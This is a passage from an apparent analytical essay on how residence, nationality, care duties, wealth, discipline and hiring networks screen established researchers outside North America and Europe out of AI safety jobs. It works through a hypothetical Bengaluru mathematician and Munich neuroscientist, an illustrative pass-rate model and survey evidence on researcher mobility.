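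India's government announced an AI safety institute in 2025, organised as a network of universities and research bodies, so the mathematician would probably take part through a funded project without changing jobs. The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras is another possible partner, though its work on fairness, explainability and policy is not closely related to singular learning theory.

Most of the opportunities in Southeast Asia are in Singapore. FAR.AI employs people there directly, Nanyang Technological University hosts the government's safety institute, and the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists a remote research scientist post at Neo Research.

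### Training schemes for newcomers

Many of the openings outside the hubs are fellowships. PIBBSS (2026) is running one in Cape Town from November to February for about 20 researchers from fields such as neuroscience, mathematics and philosophy. It accepts people of any nationality and pays $3,000 a month plus accommodation, weekday meals and a return flight. The London version, which Principles of Intelligence ran last summer, paid $4,000 a month plus help with housing.

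The Cape Town fellowship is for people at doctoral and postdoctoral level, though others with comparable experience can apply. It isn't a job, so it doesn't justify resigning a professorship. It pays $3,000 a month, which is close to what the mathematician earns in Bengaluru, so the household would lose little income if he or she took a few months of unpaid leave. The neuroscientist would take a large pay cut. Both would finish with a mentor in AI safety who could give them the reference they lack.

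### What distance costs

Access to models may be the hardest thing to get from a distance. Resolution's founders expect labs to withhold some of their most capable models from general release for long periods, and to share them only with outside groups that have invested heavily in security. A university department is unlikely to meet that standard. A remote employee of a large nonprofit might get access through their employer, unless the security rules require them to work on site. Plenty of research doesn't need such models, though. FAR.AI, for example, runs many of its experiments on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

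Computing power is available anywhere with a good internet connection, but it is expensive. Anthropic gives each fellow in its four-month programme about $15,000 a month for computing, which would be $180,000 over a year, nearly five times the mathematician's salary. Experimentalists therefore need a grant or an employer with its own machines, while someone proving theorems about neural networks can manage with far less computing.

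Advice from colleagues is harder to replace when working remotely. Resolution's founders argue that science moves fastest when talented people talk regularly in the same building, and that groups which exchange ideas only every six months will have few chances to learn from each other if superintelligent AI is a few years away. They were arguing for a single large organisation, though they also hire remote staff. In the Australian and New Zealand survey, 14 of the 36 people who answered had often or always felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing an AI safety career, which also suggests a problem.

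Timaeus tries to make up for distance with staff retreats twice a year and travel to conferences. It schedules only two to three hours of meetings a week, which suits people in awkward time zones but gives newcomers few chances to ask basic questions. Its 25 percent hub bonus roughly indicates how much it values having people together, though some of that presumably compensates for high rents.

People who want to influence the labs may also have to join them. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist at the University of Toronto, announced this summer that he was joining OpenAI. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, he thinks a machine-learning lab is the best place for him to work on AI safety. Daniel Murfet left the University of Melbourne in early 2025 for a nonprofit that hires remotely, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. MATS's *Dan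 Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* now lists his location as the San Francisco Bay Area. Two cases are too few to show a trend, but both mathematicians could probably have negotiated to work from almost anywhere.

### What staying keeps

A professor who stays in their post keeps a salary that doesn't depend on a few donors, and can drop a failed AI safety project without losing the job. One who resigns to work remotely for a nonprofit loses that security. The mathematician would also lose the campus flat. With either arrangement, the family doesn't have to move, the parent keeps their carer and the spouse can keep working.

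The chance to supervise students is an underrated reason to stay. At Melbourne, Murfet supervised Liam Carroll's master's thesis on how singular learning theory might explain what neural networks learn. Carroll is now an AI safety researcher at the Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit, and Timaeus helps fund his position, according to Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*. In a city like Bengaluru or Buenos Aires, which has many strong students and hardly any senior people to supervise them, a professor who stays could matter more than another theorist in Berkeley.

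The mathematician could begin with one day a week of paid work and a student project, then spend ten weeks at ARC. This would take a summer and perhaps some unpaid leave, and they would learn whether the work suits them while they still have a permanent job. The neuroscientist could train small networks in Munich to study critical periods, with a grant for computing. If the results depended on the model's scale, they would have good reason to apply for Anthropic's remote exception or to reconsider moving.

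## Which senior researchers are screened out

The established researchers most likely to be kept out of AI safety live outside North America and Europe, hold a passport that makes visas slow or impossible to get, and have a partner, children or parents who can't easily move. Nobody has counted them, because people who never apply leave almost no record. Most of the evidence comes from studies of researchers who are younger or already work in machine learning. It suggests that these constraints are serious, but also that many researchers wouldn't move into AI safety even without them, because they aren't interested or because employers prefer people they know.

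### How the constraints multiply

This example compares two hypothetical groups of 100 equally able researchers, all interested in AI safety. Group A lives in North America or Western Europe, and group B lives elsewhere. To take a job, each researcher needs a salary that supports their household, a location where they are willing to live, permission to work there, and a family that can manage the move. The pass rates below are invented.

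| Stage | Group A pass rate | Group A left | Group B pass rate | Group B left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 100 | | 100 |
| Pay | 70% | 70 | 80% | 80 |
| Place | 60% | 42 | 40% | 32 |
| Permit | 90% | 38 | 50% | 16 |
| Family | 70% | 26 | 50% | 8 |

Pay screens out a smaller share of group B because its members usually earn less at home. Each of the other stages is less than twice as hard for group B as for group A, but group A still ends up with more than three times as many people.

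Fixing one stage helps only somewhat. If 90 percent of group B could get a permit, 14 people would get through instead of 8. A remote job removes the place and permit stages and most of the family stage, so up to 80 members of group B could take one. But few such jobs exist, and because they pay less than the labs do, fewer than 80 would pass the pay stage.

### When the same people fail several stages

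A researcher with no children and plenty of savings is more likely to pass several of the stages. Multiplying the pass rates doesn't account for this, because it assumes that passing one stage doesn't affect someone's chances at the next.

Suppose half of group B is mobile and half is rooted. Among the mobile researchers, 70 percent pass the place stage and 80 percent pass the family stage. Among the rooted ones, the rates are only 10 and 20 percent. The averages are still 40 and 50 percent, but 29 of the 100 researchers pass both stages instead of 20. After pay and permits, about 12 remain instead of 8.

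In the extreme case, everyone who passes the hardest stage also passes all the others. Group A then ends with 60 people and group B with 40, a much smaller gap. Raising group B's permit rate to 90 percent would add nobody, because the people who gained permits would still fail the place stage.

A strong record helps someone get an O-1A visa, but building one takes decades, and by then many researchers have teenagers or ageing parents. If the people who could get a permit are mostly those whose families can't move, fewer than 8 members of group B will get through, and possibly none.

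So with the same pass rates, the result for group B could be anything from 0 to 40. Even a good estimate of how many researchers each constraint stops would not be enough to work out how many the field loses in total.

### Why staff surveys miss these people

In the original version of the model, 34 people get jobs and 20 fail at the permit stage. A survey of the 34 might make permits look like a minor problem, because all of them would have permission to work and the 20 who failed would not be included.

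Surveying everyone who considered a job would be better but would still understate the immigration barrier. In group B, 68 of the original 100 people drop out over pay or location before they look into visas. Only 16 would say that the lack of a permit stopped them, although 50 of the 100 could not have got one.

The same bias affects studies of eminent scientists. *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) found only one person born in a low-income or lower-middle-income country among the science Nobel laureates since 2000. It found many people from such countries among the gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Studies that start from lists of prizewinning scientists therefore miss people from these countries who showed talent as teenagers.

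An IMF article (2021) on related research reports that Olympiad participants born in low-income countries later publish 34 percent fewer mathematics papers than equally talented participants from high-income countries. Barriers to moving are only one possible reason, since money and university teaching at home also differ.

Data on where researchers come from can also hide the problem. In February and March 2022, an interviewer spoke to 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. The project chose 92 of them from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML 2021, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five through recommendations.

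| Country | First degree there | Working there in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 57 |
| China | 11 | 4 |
| India | 11 | 0 or 1 |
| Canada | 6 | 9 |
| Iran | 3 | 0 or 1 |
| Britain | 2 | 7 |

The published data group together all countries with only one person, so the exact figures for India and Iran are unknown. Even so, at least 17 of the 22 people with a first degree from China or India were working somewhere else. Researchers from India made up 11 percent of the sample, but nearly all of them had already emigrated, so we can learn little from their experience about a mathematician still living in Bengaluru.

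The sample was also junior. It included 38 doctoral students and three full professors, and the median researcher had started a doctorate six years earlier.

### How much visas matter to researchers

Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) provide the best survey of AI researchers' views on immigration in *Skilled and Mobile*. In autumn 2019 they contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17 percent) answered. Among those living in the United States, 69 percent said visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to high-quality AI research there. The figure was 44 percent in Britain, 29 percent in Canada, and 10 to 18 percent in Switzerland, China, Germany and France.

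Respondents were judging the effect on research in their country, so an American professor who had lost a foreign student could agree without ever having needed a visa. The British figure comes from 54 people and could easily be ten points too high or too low. Zwetsloot and colleagues found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities and had somewhat weaker publication records.

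Fewer respondents thought about visas when considering whether to move themselves. Ease of immigration mattered to 47 percent, compared with 91 percent for professional opportunities and 60 percent for friends and family in the destination. Immigration difficulties where they already lived mattered to 24 percent overall, but to 40 percent of those in the United States who had earned their first degree abroad and so were probably not citizens.

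A much larger survey seems to contradict these results. ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, asked about 10,000 researchers worldwide what mattered most in choosing where to look for work. According to Times Higher Education's *Visa concerns ‘low on the list’ for travelling academics* (2019), only 7 percent put visas first, while 21 percent chose salary and 18 percent location. Visas also came second among the factors respondents considered least important. In Scientific American's *Scientists on the Move*, a ResearchGate employee concluded that difficulty getting legal permission won't deter scientists from working abroad.

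Both sets of results can be true because the questions were different. ResearchGate asked people for their top priority, and hardly anyone wants a job because of its visa, but people who need a visa can't take the job without one.

Many researchers also don't need a visa for the places they have in mind, so a survey average can make a serious problem for a minority look trivial. As an invented example, suppose 20 of every 100 respondents can't move easily. If 7 of those 20 and none of the other 80 put visas first, the figure is 7 percent across the whole survey but 35 percent among the people affected.

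Almost 70 percent of respondents to the ResearchGate survey were open to moving, which is good evidence that visa rules don't stop people from wanting to move. The survey can't show how many would succeed. Eurodoc, which represents doctoral candidates and junior researchers in Europe, cites surveys from 2022 and 2024 of people who had held Marie Curie fellowships, an EU scheme that sends researchers abroad. These former fellows reported visas and residence permits among their main obstacles.

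Visas are probably a bigger concern now than they were in 2019, at least in the United States. Ostertag (2026), in *13 Percent of NIH Researchers Reported That Their Labs Lost Researchers*, summarises a survey of 1,000 researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Thirteen percent said their labs had lost researchers to other countries, and immigration policy had forced some scientists to turn down offers. McKenzie reports that the share of new physics PhDs who left the country rose. The underlying study did not collect their reasons, but it names changes in visa policy and science funding as likely contributors.

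In a March 2025 poll by the journal Nature, more than 75 percent of about 1,600 researchers said they were considering leaving the United States, according to the Association of American Universities. Unhappy readers were probably more likely to answer, and considering a move is much easier than making one. If many do leave, more senior people will be looking for work in Canada, Britain and the rest of Europe.

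### Experienced professionals trying to get in

The 18 professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* averaged 15 years' experience, so they are the closest available match for established researchers in seniority, but few if any were senior scientists.

Hiring was slow even for people who reached the final stages. One candidate spent eight months applying to manage a small team. The employer required two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with its leaders and then a work trial. That was more than the candidate would have expected for a higher-level job in another industry.

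Another interviewee said in-person tests lasting several days are hard for people who would need a visa, a long journey or time away from other commitments. This is one person's observation, so it can't show how often such tests exclude people, but it fits what METR and other employers say about their trials.

The job search itself can be too expensive. Three interviewees could afford to change careers but knew others who couldn't. Three had won transition grants or paid fellowships, and seven had come to feel that continuing was unsustainable. Most interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article about problems in AI safety hiring, so people with bad experiences are probably overrepresented.

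Employers in the same study had plenty of good applicants for some jobs. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per hiring round who seemed ready to advance. For a job like that, removing a visa barrier might change who gets hired but would not increase the number of people in the field. Research leadership is different because the employers that MATS Research interviewed were short of people who could supervise others. Losing one capable director could also mean losing the junior posts that person would have made possible.

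### Which groups are most affected

No study has measured how these constraints affect recruitment to AI safety, so every judgement in the table is an inference. "Strong" evidence means explicit rules or good data on people similar to established researchers. "Moderate" means good data on people who differ from them in some important way. "Weak" means small samples or plausible reasoning.

| Characteristic | Who probably loses most | Evidence |
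|---|---|---|
| Residence | People outside North America and Europe | Moderate |
| Nationality | Citizens of countries under US entry bans, and people born in India | Strong on who, none on how many |
| Age | People over about 45 | Moderate |
| Sex | Women, by a modest and shrinking margin | Moderate, with exceptions |
| Care duties | Parents of teenagers, especially mothers | Strong for parents, weak for those caring for older relatives |
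| Wealth | People without savings | Moderate for students, weak for professors |
| Discipline | People who don't write code | Weak |

Residence and nationality often go together but have separate effects. A British citizen who teaches in Bengaluru can take a job in London without a visa. An Indian citizen with a US green card can work for almost any lab in San Francisco, but an Indian citizen living in Bengaluru without a green card would have to move and get a visa.

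Living far from a hub can hold researchers back long before they apply for a job, because without computing power or access to models they may never build the record that an employer wants to see. A Brookings essay on AI safety in Africa argues that cost and strict visa requirements could also exclude African researchers from international safety networks. It cites a study of data scientists who use Zindi, an African platform for machine-learning competitions. Only 1 percent had their own access to graphics processors, the chips that run most AI experiments, and 4 percent paid for access online. The rest used ordinary laptops or free services with tight limits. Sienka Dounia, an African alignment researcher, told the essay's writer that requests for access to models met with scepticism.

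The evidence on nationality is stronger because governments write the distinctions into their rules, through entry bans, green-card queues and security vetting that treat equally able people differently. Informal suspicion can add to these barriers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes long visa delays for Chinese researchers in the United States from 2018 and a series of espionage cases, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they had felt racially profiled by the US government. Some Chinese researchers who could get a visa may therefore decide not to apply.

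Older researchers seem less likely to move, but age itself may not be the reason. In the US Census data on AI researchers, the rise in departures from universities came mainly from people under 40. EURAXESS's *MORE HEI report* found that 55 percent of EU university researchers who had never worked abroad had actively considered it, and that postdocs were the most likely to have considered it. Children, homes and pensions probably explain much of the difference. A healthy 55-year-old with grown-up children may find moving easier than a 42-year-old with two children at school, and will usually have a better research record to show an immigration officer.

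Worldwide, women researchers move between countries somewhat less often than men. *A gender perspective on the global migration of scholars* (Zhao, Akbaritabar and colleagues, 2023) used 33 million publications to trace these moves. Between 2013 and 2017, 4.6 percent of women and 5.6 percent of men moved, so women were about 18 percent less likely to move. Women also moved shorter distances on average, but the gap had narrowed since 1998.

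The gender gap in who moves varies a great deal by region and subject. In the Middle East and North Africa, the ratio of men to women was on average 2.5 times higher among researchers who moved than among all researchers, according to *Analysing Scientific Mobility and Collaboration in the Middle East and North Africa* (2020). But *International Migration in Academia and Citation Performance* (2021) found that among researchers with ties to Germany, in the subjects with the fewest women, women made up a larger share of those who had moved than of those who had stayed. Neither study can separate women who couldn't move from those who didn't want to.

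Machine learning also has few women to begin with. Men made up 91 percent of the respondents to the 2019 immigration survey and 90 percent of the 97 interviewees. Recruiting biologists or philosophers could widen the pool, but women from those fields would still face the difficulties of moving.

The evidence is strongest for care duties. Azoulay and colleagues found that elite life scientists, who closely resemble established researchers, were reluctant to move when they had teenage children. FREE Policy Briefs' *Why Scientists Move (and Why Should We Care)?* (2016) describes an earlier study based on US Census data, in which children of any age made women less likely to move, while only children of high-school age had this effect on men. There is no comparable evidence on scientists who care for ageing parents, though caring for parents could easily matter more for someone like the mathematician.

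The clearest evidence on wealth comes from Agarwal and colleagues' 2019 survey of 610 teenagers who had recently participated in Olympiads. Among those from developing countries, 66 percent would have liked to study in the United States but only 25 percent did. Asked why they hadn't applied to US universities, 57 percent called tuition or living costs a very important reason, while about 11 to 15 percent of participants said the same of the immigration climate. When offered a hypothetical choice between a better university without funding and a lower-ranked one with funding, those from developing countries were 27 percentage points more likely than the others to choose the funded one.

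Money should be a smaller barrier for a professor with a job offer than for a student, because the professor will earn a salary instead of paying tuition. But money can still limit who is able to look for a job. Someone with a year's savings can retrain on unpaid leave and pay for their family's visas before the employer reimburses them, but someone supporting relatives on an Indian or Nigerian academic salary usually can't.

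A researcher's discipline matters mainly in hiring. Many employers test programming, which favours physicists over philosophers and laboratory biologists, and a work visa can be harder to justify when the degree doesn't obviously match the job. Employers may also misjudge unfamiliar careers. In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, someone with more than 20 years in public health wrote that several people had called former government employees too rigid for AI safety, although the commenter's own work had involved making decisions under great uncertainty. A single comment is weak evidence, but it shows how experience can count against someone.

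Residence, nationality and care duties all count against the mathematician in Bengaluru, who also has little money to spare by Western standards. The neuroscientist in Munich has only the permit and the permanent post to worry about. Even if the two are equally good at alignment research, the field is far more likely to get the neuroscientist.

### Other reasons researchers stay away

Many researchers wouldn't join AI safety even if there were no barriers. Of the 97 people interviewed in 2022, 55 responded about working on alignment, and only 13 of those were potentially interested. The true share is probably lower, because the interviewer tended not to ask people who rejected the arguments for AI risk. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a more specific research question or better incentives. Those who weren't interested mostly had other priorities or felt the problem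 wasn't theirs to solve.

Adding this level of interest to the model as a first stage would leave 6 people in group A and 2 in group B. Lack of interest would then remove more people than any of the four constraints, but group A would still do more than three times as well. Low interest can explain why few researchers enter the field, but it explains the gap between regions only if interest also differs by region.

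The evidence on regional interest is mixed. The Brookings essay describes little regional interest in AI safety in Africa, where most AI funding goes to problems such as health, agriculture and education. But UK AISI's Alignment Project drew applications from 42 countries when researchers didn't have to move. A lack of interest can also result from the constraints themselves, because some people may ignore the field if they assume they could never get a job in it.

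Lack of awareness was a plausible explanation in early 2022, when 76 percent of the interviewees had heard of AI safety and 41 percent of AI alignment. Both figures are surely higher now among machine-learning researchers, but many scientists in other fields may still not know that anyone would pay them to do this work. About six months after the interviews, 15 percent of follow-up respondents said the interview had led them to do something new at work, so a good conversation may do more than a relocation grant for some researchers.

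Some applicants are a poor fit. One employer in *New talent is coming to AI safety* found that people with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials. Others have the skills but know too little about the field. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* (gergo, 2025) argues that many capable applicants are rejected early because they lack this "context". BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers will accept a strong record from another field but want evidence that the person has thought seriously about AI risk.

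Rejecting people who lack the context a job depends on is reasonable unless they could catch up quickly. Several employers quoted in *AI safety is maturing* thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most non-research jobs in weeks. One reader doubted that anyone could do so without a lot of individual mentoring. Learning to choose good research problems in a new field presumably takes much longer, so the reader's doubts apply even more to scientists.

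The strongest rival explanation is that employers hire people they know. A handful of senior staff contributed to *AI safety is maturing*, and all but one said or implied that personal connections were the most common way of hiring for non-research jobs. In the later interviews, five people involved in hiring described questions that rewarded familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events a candidate had attended. The MATS Research interviews showed that research hiring also relied on trusted colleagues.

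Personal networks also matter outside AI safety. Complexity Science Hub describes a study of 172,000 scientists' early-career moves, which found that where they went was strongly linked to their personal networks. The link extended even to the collaborators of a scientist's co-authors.

A preference for known people would exclude many outsiders who already live in Berkeley and need no visa. If they fail to enter the field about as often as equally able outsiders abroad, visas and distance matter less than they appear to. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. Respondents to the survey in Australia and New Zealand rated the lack of local, well-paid jobs as a bigger obstacle than the lack of local networks, which hints that distance may matter more than being unknown.

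The two explanations also reinforce each other. Researchers who live far from the hubs have fewer chances to meet the people whose recommendations count, and may need a visa for each conference or short visit. The main obstacle for a physicist in San Francisco is probably the lack of a trusted referee, while a philosopher in Lagos could find an excellent referee online and still be unable to take the job.
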